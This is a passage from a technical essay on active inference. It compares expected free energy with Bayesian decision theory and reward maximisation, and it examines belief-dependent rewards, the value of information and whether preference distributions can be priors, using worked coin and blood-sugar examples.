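The money has a log preference of ln 0.3 = −1.20 and reveals nothing about the coin. Both cards have a log preference of ln 0.2 = −1.61, so looking has that expected log preference whatever the value of *p*. Because the card reveals the coin, the information gain from looking is the entropy of the agent's belief, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

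| Probability of heads | Information gain from looking | Total score for looking | Score for the money | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | −1.28 | −1.20 | Money |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | −1.00 | −1.20 | Look |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.92 | −1.20 | Look |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.28 | −1.20 | Money |

The agent looks whenever the information gain is above 0.41, the difference between the two log preferences. This happens when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.86.

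No reward function over these outcomes gives the same pattern of choices. If one did, the agent would have to take the money at *p* = 0.1 and at *p* = 0.9, which requires

$$\begin{aligned} r(\text{money}) &> 0.1\, r(\text{heads}) + 0.9\, r(\text{tails}) \\ r(\text{money}) &> 0.9\, r(\text{heads}) + 0.1\, r(\text{tails}) \end{aligned}$$

Averaging the two inequalities gives r(money) > 0.5 r(heads) + 0.5 r(tails), so the agent should also take the money at *p* = 0.5, but it looks at the coin instead.

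The equivalence still fails if the reward depends on both the state and the action, as Wald's loss does. The expected reward of each action is still an average of its rewards in the two states, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. So the advantage of looking over taking the money, plotted against *p*, is a straight line. A line that is below zero at 0.1 and 0.9 can't be above zero at 0.5.

The equivalence fails because Wald's loss has to be a single number for each combination of state and action, while the information an agent gains also depends on its prior belief. For example, if the coin is heads and the agent looks, it gains 0.69 nats if it had given heads a probability of 0.5, 0.11 nats if 0.9, and 2.30 nats if 0.1.

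We can also apply Wald's test directly, using the agent's negative log preferences as losses. Whether the coin is heads or tails, looking has a loss of 1.61 and taking the money has a loss of 1.20. Taking the money dominates looking, so looking is inadmissible and isn't optimal under any prior, just like carrying the broken umbrella.

This result applies only to the whole pattern of choices, because for any single value of *p* we can easily find rewards that make the agent's choice optimal. It also depends on the precision β, which multiplies the difference of 0.41 between the log preferences. When β is above about 1.7, the product is larger than any information the coin can provide, so the agent always takes the money.

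### Rewards that depend on beliefs

The translation works again if we allow the reward to depend on what the agent believes. The standard model for decisions under incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent doesn't see the state directly, so it acts on a belief *b*, which is a probability distribution over states. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the possible states:

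$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s, a)$$

This is linear in the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) describes a more general model, the ρ-POMDP, in which the reward ρ can be any function of the belief and the action. For the coin, we can set the reward for looking to ln 0.2 plus the entropy of the belief, and the reward for taking the money to ln 0.3. Maximising this reward gives the choices in the table.

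Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove a general version for problems in which an agent makes observations, each with a penalty, and then makes a final choice. An agent that minimises expected free energy step by step, assuming it will also do so later, follows the same policy as one that solves a ρ-POMDP whose reward is the ordinary reward plus the information gain. They extend this to agents that also move, provided neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. They classify a CT scan as meeting this condition, but not a biopsy.

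With this repair, the claim no longer rules much out. Suppose we want to explain an agent that looks at the coin only when it thinks the probability of heads is between 0.37 and 0.38. We can give it a reward of 1 for looking in that range, 1 for taking the money outside it, and 0 otherwise. Any policy that assigns one action to each belief is optimal under some reward built this way. An agent that likes being ignorant fits too. The Lipschitz paper's examples include a reward equal to the distance between the belief and a uniform distribution, which favours certainty, and the negative of that reward, which favours uncertainty.

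A particular belief-dependent reward can still be tested. If the agent values information gain with a fixed weight, it should stop looking at the coin when *p* falls below 0.14, and an experiment could show that it doesn't. The claim that some belief-dependent reward fits the agent's behaviour makes no such prediction.

If we repair the equivalence by letting the loss depend on the agent's belief, we also lose the connection to Wald's theorem. Wald compares rules by their risk in each state, which doesn't depend on a prior. With the new loss, we can't calculate the risk of looking in either state until we know the prior, so we can't ask whether looking is admissible and then search for a prior that justifies it.

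### Information that has a use

An agent can still seek information without being rewarded for the information itself. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for guessing correctly how the coin landed, and can look first in exchange for a 0.2 reduction in reward. If it guesses without looking, its expected reward is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If it looks, it guesses correctly and gets 0.8. It should therefore look when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

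An ordinary reward function produces the same kind of pattern here as in the first coin game, because the agent has a later choice to make. Its expected reward from the best guess is lowest at *p* = 0.5 and rises towards 1 at either end, so becoming more certain makes it better off. The first game had no later choice, so the information was useless to a reward maximiser.

Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Wei adapts Ronald Howard's 1966 definition and measures it by how much the agent's expected reward rises if it makes the later choice after seeing an observation instead of before. At *p* = 0.5 the value is 0.5, because the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1, not counting the reward lost by looking. The value can't be negative, since an agent can always ignore what it sees.

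Wei also proves that the value of a single observation is at most R_max √(2 × information gain), where R_max is the largest absolute reward, so an observation that reveals very little can't be worth much. In the guessing game this limit is 1.18, well above the true value. A large information gain doesn't guarantee any value. Looking at a hundred other coins would give the agent 69 nats of information and wouldn't improve its guess.

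Proponents sometimes describe expected utility as blind to information. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a gambling machine with three arms. One outer arm increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player doesn't know which is which. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals the good arm. After pulling an outer arm, the player can't switch to the other. They say this game confounds agents that rely on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff.

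That is true only of sequences fixed in advance. Suppose the player has two moves, and each pull of an outer arm wins or loses 1. Any fixed sequence has an expected payoff of 0. But a player who pulls the middle arm first, then the outer arm it reveals to be the winner, will win 1. An expected utility maximiser that can plan to act on what it learns therefore starts with the middle arm, even without a separate reward for information.

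### How close does the information term come to the best policy?

Wei asks whether adding information gain can make up for planning with fixed sequences of actions. He compares three planners, all of which know how the environment works and update their beliefs as they act. The Bayes-optimal planner accounts for what it will learn from later observations. The open-loop planner maximises the same reward but plans as if it will observe nothing more. The third planner, which minimises expected free energy, plans like the open-loop planner but adds information gain to its reward.

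Wei first shows that the reward implied by expected free energy is concave in the belief, so the reward at an average of two beliefs is at least as high as the average of the rewards at those beliefs. For instance, the reward for looking at the coin is −0.92 when *p* is 0.5 but −1.61 when the agent is certain of heads or tails. In an ordinary POMDP, rewards are linear in the belief and more certain beliefs generally have a higher value. Wei points out that the information term can therefore distract an agent from the task.

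Suppose the first coin game repeats, with a new toss before each round. The agent's belief returns to 0.5 every time, so the agent always prefers looking to taking the money. It gives up 0.41 in log preference per round, or about 41 over a hundred rounds, to learn toss results it will never use.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that, in some environments, rewarding an agent for information about the state makes its regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with an optimal agent that knows the environment. The result holds even if the agent already knows all the rewards and transition probabilities.

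Wei's main theorem is more favourable to expected free energy. Let J be the total reward a planner can expect, with rewards one step later counting γ times as much. Then

$$\begin{aligned} J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{open}} &\le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I \\ J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{EFE}} &\le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\, I \end{aligned}$$

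Here *I* is the average information gain under the optimal policy. C limits how much more often the other two planners reach any situation than the optimal planner does, and ε measures how bad the optimal planner's actions are by the other planners' estimates. The last term of the second bound makes it lower than the first, and Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

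The theorem needs three strong assumptions. First, the agent's preferences must be such that, on average under the optimal policy, a new observation increases reward by more than it reduces the information left to gain. Second, the ε of the planner that minimises expected free energy must be no larger than the open-loop planner's. This second assumption presupposes part of what one would like to find out. Third, the information gain must be at least 2 nats at every step.

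The last assumption lets Wei replace √(2 × information gain) with the information gain itself. Since √(2x) is no larger than *x* only when *x* is at least 2, the assumption excludes both coin games, where the gain is never more than 0.69. If the hidden state never changes, even three observations with gains of at least 2 each require more than 400 possible states, because the agent can't learn more than the entropy of its initial belief. Wei regards his assumptions as conservative, and notes that in many POMDPs the uncertainty soon disappears and the three planners hardly differ.

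Even where the assumptions hold, a lower upper bound doesn't mean better performance. If one person owes at most £900 and another at most £860, the second may still owe more. The bounds can also be too loose to be informative about either planner. Suppose the log preferences range from −2.5 to 0, γ is 0.9, C is 1 and *I* is 2. Ignoring the ε term, the bounds are 900 for the open-loop planner and 860 for the one that minimises expected free energy. But total discounted log preference lies between −25 and 0, so no two planners can differ by more than 25.

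Wei did this work at VERSES, a company that develops active inference. His conclusion holds only if the precision is suitable. At precision β, the agent maximises reward plus 1/β times the information gain, so the information term approaches zero as β grows.

### Should Bayes optimality include the value of learning?

One reply is that these comparisons use too narrow a standard. Sajid and colleagues present active inference as the sum of Bayesian decision theory and optimal Bayesian design. The first maximises expected utility, and the second chooses experiments for how much they are likely to reveal, a criterion the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. Sajid and colleagues show that expected free energy reduces to information gain when the preferences are removed, and to expected utility when the information gain is removed. In their view, an agent is Bayes optimal when it minimises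 expected free energy, and maximising expected utility is optimal only in special conditions.

On this view, looking at the coin isn't irrational, because it is a good experiment. Wei similarly ends by suggesting that "Bayes optimal" in active inference may cover optimal design as well as utility. A taste for information could also be useful in practice. A young animal exploring its surroundings can't list all the ways it might later use what it finds, so such a taste could serve it better than trying to calculate the value of each discovery.

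But the derivation doesn't show that the sum is optimal. One can add any two objectives and recover each by removing the other. If a company maximises profit plus the number of its employees, both aims are special cases of its objective, but that doesn't tell us whether one more employee is worth one more pound. Sajid and colleagues' formula likewise contains an exchange rate between preferences and information, and they don't derive the right rate from either of the theories they combine.

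In their simulations of a T-shaped maze, agents that minimise expected free energy look for information before pursuing their goal, and agents that maximise expected utility don't. The policies are sequences of actions, so this comparison has the same weakness as the claim about the three-armed machine. An expected utility maximiser that could respond to what it found might also look for information first.

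People can use "Bayes-optimal" in the wider sense, but Wald's theorem then doesn't support the claim that active inference is Bayes-optimal. In Wald's sense, looking at the coin isn't optimal under any prior when the losses come from the agent's own log preferences.

### Planning over future beliefs

In sophisticated inference, an agent considers how each possible observation would change its beliefs and what it would then do. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this recursive scheme can maximise reward at high precision. Friston and colleagues use the three-armed machine to explain how it differs from a simpler scheme. The simpler agent pulls the middle arm because doing so will reduce its uncertainty. The sophisticated agent also works out that it will then be able to choose whichever arm turns out to be good.

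This makes the agent value information as the Bayes-optimal planner does. It therefore no longer needs the information term to make up for ignoring later observations, but sophisticated inference keeps the term. Friston and colleagues say that their scheme recovers a form of Bayesian reinforcement learning in a limiting case, and that expected free energy also makes an agent seek information "beyond what is necessary for solving a particular task". Wei therefore says that we can no longer see this scheme as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. Part of its objective is already identical to the optimal one, and adding the information term makes the full objective different.

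In the guessing game, let *c* be the reward the agent gives up to look at the coin, and let *p* be 0.5. A reward maximiser compares 1 − *c* with 0.5, so it will give up at most 0.5 to look. Cooper and Velasquez's version of recursive planning adds the observation's information gain of 0.69, so the agent compares 1 − *c* + 0.69 with 0.5. It will give up as much as 1.19, even though looking can increase its reward from the guess by only 0.5.

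The agent's loss from overvaluing information is limited when the hidden state is fixed and the agent plans all the way to the end. The total information it can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its initial belief, so at precision β it loses at most that entropy divided by β compared with the optimal policy. This limit is 0.69/β for the coin and 4.16/β for 64 equally likely states. If the state keeps changing, as when someone tosses the coin again each round, the agent can always gain more information and the loss has no such limit.

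In practice, planners can rarely look ahead to the end of a task, and the information term may help when they can't. Cooper and Velasquez compared planners with and without the term that looked the same number of steps ahead. In a diagnosis task with four conditions and two tests, where both planners looked three steps ahead, adding the term raised the success rate from 89.2% to 97.1% and the average reward from −2.37 to −1.50. In a search for a target among 64 tiles, where both looked two steps ahead, it raised the success rate from 2.5% to 66.5%.

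With planners that looked six steps ahead, the information term made little difference in the Tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. When the task was to inspect eight components, the term raised accuracy from 73.0% to 87.9% but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60. It also caused too much exploration in a simple two-state task where the penalty for a wrong choice was no larger than the reward for a right one.

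A planner that looked all the way ahead would earn at least as much expected reward as any other, so the improvements must come from compensating for the limited horizon. With 64 tiles, two scans are rarely enough to identify the target, so a planner that looks only two steps ahead has little reason to start scanning unless its objective includes the information term. These results support using information gain as a rule of thumb for planners with limited foresight, but they don't show that it is equivalent to reward.

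### What is a nat worth?

Cooper and Velasquez say that active inference needs no tuning because it measures both information and preferences in nats, which fixes the weight on information at 1. But their experiments use rewards directly, such as 10 for a correct diagnosis and −50 for a wrong one, instead of converting them into log preferences. The choice of unit therefore affects how much weight information gets relative to reward. Recording the same rewards in units a tenth as large would have made the numbers ten times larger, which has the same effect as lowering the weight on information to 0.1.

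Converting the rewards into log preferences would put both terms in nats, but one would still have to choose β. The best weight also depends on what one wants from the agent. When Cooper and Velasquez tried many weights, 0.5 or 1 gave the highest reward in the five tasks they list, while weights between 20 and 200 gave the highest success rates.

*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) treats this weight as a variable. It proves that a form of regret at each step is at most the weight times the information gain, provided that some option's information gain times the weight is always at least as large as its expected loss. This condition may fail if the weight is too low, but raising it weakens the guarantee.

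Kandemir and Çelikok show that when an agent has to learn how its actions work, no constant exchange rate between information and reward is right. The information it gains about transition probabilities, which they call novelty, falls as 1/N after N attempts at an action, while the typical error in the action's estimated value falls only as 1/√N. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, for example, novelty falls by a factor of 100 and the error by a factor of 10.

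A bonus based on novelty therefore shrinks too fast to correct an unlucky early estimate. If an agent always takes the highest-scoring action and the weight on novelty is constant, it may permanently abandon the best action in some environments. The probability of this doesn't approach zero as the number of episodes grows, so the agent's expected total regret grows in proportion to that number. The same objective can also make the agent too curious about repeated coin tosses.

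Kandemir and Çelikok correct this by using the square root of novelty, multiplied mainly by the range of possible future values. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps, provided the agent's grouping of states loses nothing that matters. But when the reward function is fixed, the guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, an established method that explores according to its uncertainty about value.

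The corrected version does better when an adversary chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI can then permanently stop choosing the best action, because its exploration bonus is reliable for goals fixed in advance but not for goals chosen in response to its errors. A bonus based on novelty stays reliable for any goal, because novelty doesn't depend on the goal. Kandemir and Çelikok suggest this could matter for agents that set their own goals from experience, such as an animal whose bodily set points adapt to its history.

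## Is the preference distribution a prior in the agent's own model?

An agent's generative model already assigns a probability to every observation, and these probabilities usually differ from the agent's preferences. Active inference researchers still call the preference distribution a prior, which suggests that it is one of the agent's beliefs about the world. Researchers have either kept the preferences outside the model or changed the model to include them. Both options weaken the claim that a goal is simply something the agent expects.

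### Preferences that no prior can produce

The prior over states and the likelihood together fix the probability of each observation, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood:

$$P(o) = \sum_s P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose a person with diabetes checks her blood sugar with a meter that reads either "normal" or "abnormal" and is right 80% of the time, whether her blood sugar is normal or not. If she gives normal blood sugar a prior probability of *p*, her model gives a normal reading a probability of 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*. That probability is 0.2 when *p* is 0 and 0.8 when *p* is 1, so no prior can move it outside that range.

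Now suppose her preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.95 to a normal reading. For this to be the marginal likelihood, *p* would have to be (0.95 − 0.2)/0.6, or 1.25. A probability can't exceed 1, so her preference distribution doesn't correspond to any prior over states.

A weaker preference, such as 0.74, does correspond to a prior, with *p* = 0.9. But if her medical history suggests that *p* is 0.5, her model gives a normal reading a probability of 0.5. To raise that probability to 0.74, she would have to become more confident about her health because she wants to be healthy.

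Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, trace the confusion to notation. Active inference papers often write P(o) for both the preferences and the marginal likelihood, although the marginal likelihood changes as the agent learns about its situation and preferences usually stay constant. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, state that the preference "is the same as the evidence", meaning the marginal likelihood.

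In a 2026 version of their paper, Champion and colleagues prove that taking this literally can force an agent's preferences to match its prior beliefs. Suppose the woman's prior probability of normal blood sugar is 0.5 and her preferred probability is 0.9. After a normal reading, Bayes' rule raises the first to 0.8 and the second to 0.97. If we update both using the same meter accuracy and require the same result after every reading, the two starting probabilities must be equal. Champion and colleagues add that this problem seems to arise only in older presentations, not in the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston.

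### Four formulas and two starting points

To avoid the double meaning, Champion and colleagues use a forecast distribution F for what the agent predicts and a target distribution T for what it wants. They then compare four formulas that researchers have used for expected free energy. Two of them are the equivalent forms given earlier, which involve preferences over observations, and we can call their common value G_o. The other two involve preferences over states:

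$$\begin{aligned} G_s(a) &= D_{KL}\big[F(s \mid a)\,\|\,T(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{F(s \mid a)}\,H\big[P(o \mid s)\big] \\ &= -\,H\big[F(s \mid a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{F(o,s \mid a)}\big[\ln T(o,s)\big] \end{aligned}$$

To connect the two pairs, Champion and colleagues assume that the target has the same likelihood as the generative model, T(o | s) = P(o | s). The woman then wants the readings her meter would give in the states she prefers. Under this assumption, G_o is never larger than G_s.

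If we define expected free energy as G_o, we can recover all four formulas, with the state formulas as upper bounds. But according to Champion and colleagues, nobody has derived G_o from first principles. If we define it as G_s, the 2022 textbook derives it from the assumption that the agent comes to occupy its preferred states. The observation formulas are then only lower bounds, so an action that makes one of them small may still leave expected free energy large.

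The shared likelihood also restricts preferences over observations, which must now equal the sum of P(o | s)T(s) over states. With the 80% meter, they have to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. In Champion and colleagues' example, a sensor is right 60% of the time and the preference for one reading is 0.8, which would require state preferences of 2 and −1. When there are as many observations as states, every preference is available only if each state always produces its own distinct observation, so a meter that is sometimes wrong rules some preferences out.

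Champion and colleagues leave open whether minimising G_s leads to different behaviour from minimising G_o. In the meter example, it can. If the woman's preferred probability of normal blood sugar is 0.9, her preferred probability of a normal reading is 0.74. One treatment makes her blood sugar normal for certain, and another does so with probability 0.75. Both treatments have an ambiguity of 0.50, so only the divergences affect how G_s and G_o rank them.

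| Treatment | Divergence over states | Divergence over readings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal for certain | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Normal with probability 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.020 |

An agent that minimises G_s takes the less reliable treatment, and one that minimises G_o takes the certain one. This difference also contradicts Champion and colleagues' remark that minimising the upper bound will minimise expected free energy. The action with the lowest bound needn't have the lowest expected free energy, although a low bound does guarantee a low value.

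### What a separate target gives up

One can drop the shared likelihood and specify a target over observations alone. The woman can then prefer a normal reading with weight 0.95 while expecting one with probability 0.5. Planning works as usual. The 2026 version makes clearer than the 2024 version that ordinary implementations are coherent whether they use preferences over observations or over states. The restriction matters to someone who needs both kinds of preference in one agent or wants to move freely between the formulas.

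The drawback is that the preferences are no longer beliefs. Champion and colleagues explicitly say the preferences are not part of the generative model. The woman doesn't expect a normal reading with 95% probability, so an unfulfilled expectation can't explain why she acts. Perception and planning also no longer strictly share an objective. She interprets a reading by minimising variational free energy, which depends on her generative model, and chooses a treatment by minimising expected free energy, which depends on a forecast and a target. The two are connected only because her interpretation feeds into the forecast.

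Preferences over states would avoid the impossible priors, since any distribution over states is allowed. But they would still differ from the agent's beliefs about which state it is in. They are also hard to specify when the agent's neural network has learned its own hidden states, because a designer may not know what those states represent.

Drawing on physics, Friston and other proponents replied in 2023 that preferences describe the steady state to which a system returns, in which case they might equal the marginal likelihood after all. They also showed that the formulas for expected free energy coincide when random fluctuations are negligible. Champion and colleagues answer that an agent is not always at its steady state. A thirsty animal, for example, needs to act because its present condition is unusual for it. And if fluctuations are negligible, so is ambiguity, and the agent has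 no sensor errors to correct.

### Putting preferences into the model

Parr and Friston compare two places where preferences could enter a generative model. In the usual scheme, preferences enter through the prior over policies. The agent weights each policy π by exp(−G(π)) times P(π), where P(π) represents any fixed bias, such as habit. This is a prior in the agent's own model, but it concerns what the agent will do and doesn't distort its beliefs about anything else. The woman can expect to take her medication without expecting her next reading to be normal.

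Parr and Friston argue by contradiction that an agent should have this particular prior. If an agent that minimises free energy didn't expect to choose policies that minimise it, it would choose others, and so it wouldn't minimise free energy. However, this argument doesn't establish which quantity the agent should expect to minimise in the future. When Parr and Friston derive the probabilities of policies from variational free energy alone, they get only a cost for changing beliefs about states, with no preferences in it. They find this unsatisfying because it ignores future observations, and they introduce expected free energy as an assumption.

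Their alternative, generalised free energy, treats future observations as hidden variables and puts preferences into the model of outcomes. They multiply the likelihood by the preference distribution and renormalise:

$$P_{\text{new}}(o \mid s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,p^*(o)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid s)\,p^*(o')$$

With a preference of 0.95 for a normal reading, the model's probability of that reading is now 0.99 when the woman's blood sugar is normal and 0.83 when it is abnormal. This puts the preference in the model, but only by making her wrong about her meter. If her prior is 0.5, the overall probability of a normal reading is 0.91, not 0.95. Parr and Friston accept that the preference can't be interpreted as model evidence in this version, and describe it as a prior that contributes to the evidence.

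The derivation also has a gap. Parr and Friston's expression for generalised free energy omits Z along with the constants, but Z depends on the state, since it is 0.77 when blood sugar is normal and 0.23 when blood sugar is abnormal. Without Z, the product of likelihood and preference is not a probability distribution over observations.

Parr and Friston tested both schemes in a T-shaped maze. A reward was in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm showed which. Both simulated agents went to the cue first and then to the reward. At the first step, the agent using expected free energy predicted that it would stay by the cue, whereas the agent using generalised free energy predicted that it would end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. This optimism also affected its beliefs about earlier steps.

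Parr and Friston suggest that such optimism is necessary for action, because if we didn't believe we would eat dinner, we would have no reason to shop for ingredients. Their own simulation is evidence against this, because the agent that expected to stay by the cue still collected the reward just as successfully.

### Keeping the goal apart from beliefs about the world

Control as inference puts the goal in a separate optimality variable, whose probability is proportional to exp(r) for a reward of *r*. The agent assumes its behaviour will be optimal and infers which actions would make that likely. Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, argue that this separation keeps the agent's model of the world accurate, whereas active inference biases the model towards valuable observations.

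In their version of active inference, the biased model is the preference distribution over observations multiplied by the ordinary posterior over states. For the woman with a prior of 0.5, this again implies that the meter reads normal in 83% of abnormal cases. Millidge and colleagues describe the drawback as a lost degree of freedom, since the same part of the model must represent both what the agent will observe and what it wants to observe.

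The bias also has the benefit of adding an information gain term to the agent's objective. Because the biased model contains the posterior over states, this term compares what the agent will believe after an observation with what it believed before. Control as inference encodes value in a likelihood instead and has no such term. Its agents explore by acting more randomly, without seeking informative observations.

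But a separate variable doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. Suppose an agent takes a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 0 or 2. If it then assumes that its behaviour was optimal, it will put the chance of getting 2 at e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. Millidge and colleagues prevent this by requiring the agent's predictions to follow its model of how states change, so that it can influence the world only by acting. They note that without this requirement agents typically become risk-seeking.

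Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, compare active inference with an approach that keeps an explicit utility. The agent has a prior p₀ over actions, such as a habit, and pays a cost for departing from it. If V(a) is the expected utility of an action, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[V(a)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{KL}\big[p\,\|\,p_0\big], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta V(a)}$$

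Suppose a farmer has fertilised her field in half of all past years and expects fertilising to raise her utility by 1. At β = 1 she fertilises with probability 0.73, and at β = 5 with probability 0.99. Her goal is not part of her prior over her own actions or her beliefs about soil and crops. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that this approach has difficulties too. It doesn't explain where the utility comes from, and an agent that had to calculate the best trade-off would need still more resources. They suggest treating the trade-off as a description of the agent's behaviour, not of its reasoning.

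Gottwald and Braun's main objection to active inference concerns the word "inference". In variational inference, one adjusts a distribution *q* until it fits a fixed reference, which comes from a model and some data. The most common form of active inference builds expected free energy into the reference, and expected free energy depends on *q*. The reference therefore changes as one adjusts *q*, so it is unclear what the fitting achieves. Gottwald and Braun report that researchers usually ignore this dependence and alternate between two objectives, one for perception and one for action. In their grid-world simulations, agents that accounted for the dependence could behave very differently from those that ignored it. They also show that another form of active inference, which multiplies the preferences directly into the model, is a special case of control as inference.

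### Adding epistemic priors

de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, propose a way to restore the single objective. They want planning to use the same inference procedure as perception, partly because an agent could interrupt such a procedure at any time and still have a usable plan. They start with a generative model of observations, states, policies and unknown parameters θ, and multiply it by a preference distribution over states. They then multiply it by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

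$$\begin{aligned} \varepsilon(\pi) &= \exp\big(H[q(s \mid \pi)]\big) \\ \varepsilon(s) &= \exp\big(-H[q(o \mid s)]\big) \\ \varepsilon(o,s) &= \exp\big(D_{KL}[q(\theta \mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid s)]\big) \end{aligned}$$

The first factor favours policies that keep many states open. A policy that leads to either of two states with equal probability has a weight of 2, and one that leads to a single known state has a weight of 1. The second factor favours states that produce predictable observations. A state in which the meter is right 80% of the time has a weight of 0.61, and one in which it is always right has a weight of 1. The third factor favours observations from which the agent would learn more about the parameters.

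The variational free energy of the enlarged model is then

$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] + D_{KL}\big[q\,\|\,P\big]$$

where P is the original generative model and G is the state version of expected free energy with an extra term for learning parameters. De Vries and colleagues interpret the divergence as a complexity cost, which they relate to limited computing resources.

This algebra is correct, but the epistemic priors are hard to understand as beliefs about the world. The first could be the agent's belief that it tends to keep its options open. The second makes states more probable because they are easy to observe, but fog isn't less common because it is hard to see through. All three also depend on *q*, the distribution that inference is supposed to produce, whereas an agent has a prior before it makes inferences.

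Gottwald and Braun's objection therefore also applies here. Suppose the woman's model has no unknown parameters and predicts that her blood sugar will be normal with probability 0.5 under some policy, while her preference distribution assigns that state 0.95. If we minimise F while letting the epistemic priors change with *q*, her prediction rises to 0.81. She also predicts that her 80% accurate meter will always be right, because the reduction in ambiguity outweighs the error. If we instead hold the epistemic priors fixed during each update and recalculate them afterwards, her prediction settles at 0.95.

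Her prediction stays at 0.5 only if we require *q* to follow the original model. The complexity term is then zero, and each policy has a probability proportional to P(π)exp(−G(π)), as in Parr and Friston's usual scheme. Millidge and colleagues impose the same kind of requirement on control as inference. De Vries and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal in simulations, and they say implementing and updating the epistemic priors is not straightforward.

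The same construction would work for other objectives. If we multiply the generative model by exp(−J(π)), for any finite cost J(π), then minimising variational free energy minimises expected cost plus complexity. If J is the number of left turns in a route, the agent will avoid turning left, and we could call exp(−J(π)) a prior belief that it seldom turns left. Being able to write expected free energy in this form is therefore no reason to prefer it to another objective.

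## What do critics say the equivalence leaves unexplained?

If every admissible rule is optimal under some prior, finding such a prior for someone's behaviour tells us little more than that the behaviour is admissible. Critics therefore ask what describing behaviour in terms of priors adds. A useful description would predict behaviour that researchers hadn't used to choose the prior, such as what the person will do when the stakes change.

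### Is the prior just a new name for the reward?

Suppose someone usually takes the stairs instead of the lift. One researcher says she values exercise 2 units more than rest. Another says she expects to exercise, and gives exercise prior odds of e² to 1 (about 7.4 to 1), which is a difference of 2 in log probability. If she starts taking the lift, both researchers will revise their numbers in the same way, so her choices between the stairs and the lift can't favour one explanation over the other.

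Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, similarly describes planning in active inference as a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory, provided that utilities and prior probabilities coincide. He admits that equating them seems odd, because someone born into poverty may think it very probable that she will lack basic goods. Proponents reply that evolution gave us the belief that bad states are improbable, since ancestors who spent a lot of time in them had fewer descendants. Gershman leaves open whether this is reasonable, but argues that anyone free to choose probabilities that match the utilities will get the same results as decision theory.

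He adds in a footnote, citing his 2012 chapter with Nathaniel Daw, that one can always write utilities as log probabilities, but that whether the beliefs and preferences people reveal in their behaviour coincide is an empirical question. Everyday behaviour suggests that they often don't. If a poor woman puts food aside for tomorrow, the natural explanation is that she thinks she may go hungry and would rather not. If she expected to be well fed, she would have no reason to save. An active inference model can represent her only by giving her a forecast and a separate preference distribution, as most implementations do.

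Gershman also says the two approaches could make different predictions when an outcome's utility doesn't match its probability, or when treating planning as inference leads to different approximations or a different implementation in the brain. For example, many active inference models use a shortcut that treats the unknowns as independent. Someone who used it to guess a stranger's height and weight would ignore that tall people tend to be heavier. Such errors would be evidence about how people make inferences, but they wouldn't show that people's goals are beliefs. Curiosity wouldn't show this either, because a utility maximiser also seeks information that it can use later.

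This objection is narrower than the familiar complaint that no experiment could refute the free-energy principle, which underlies active inference. In its broadest form, the principle concerns anything that persists by staying within a limited range of states, and some proponents regard it as mathematics rather than a theory about the world. Gershman accepts that such mathematics only has to be sound, and focuses on the theories people build on it. Their predictions depend on their assumptions, so when a prediction fails it can be hard to tell which assumption is wrong. Someone could accept the whole principle and still think that log priors are rewards in another notation, or reject it and still find preference distributions convenient for modelling choices.

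### Are explanations by reward any better?

Proponents reply that explanations by reward are circular, as in the example of the trip to a café. Friston and colleagues also doubt that anyone could easily write down a reward function that explains why you are reading their paper. They suggest that you read it because you expect reading to reduce your uncertainty about what comes next, and they use this idea to simulate eye movements that gather evidence about a scene.

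The idea that people look where they will learn most could be false, since they might look at bright or familiar things that tell them very little. But a reward for information would lead to the same eye movements, so the idea's testable content comes from the claim that people seek information, not from calling that tendency a prior.

The charge of circularity is fair when researchers infer rewards from the same behaviour they want to explain. In an experiment, though, researchers can set the rewards themselves. If they pay 3 cents for one kind of correct answer and 1 cent for another, they can calculate how a person who wants only money would answer and see whether people answer that way.

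Friston and colleagues' second reply is that priors can be judged by model evidence, the probability that a model gives to the observations. On their account, the brain increases the evidence for its model at several speeds. Neural activity changes quickly as the brain infers the current state of the world, connections between neurons change more slowly as it learns, and the structure of the model changes most slowly. An organism can therefore learn and improve its priors.

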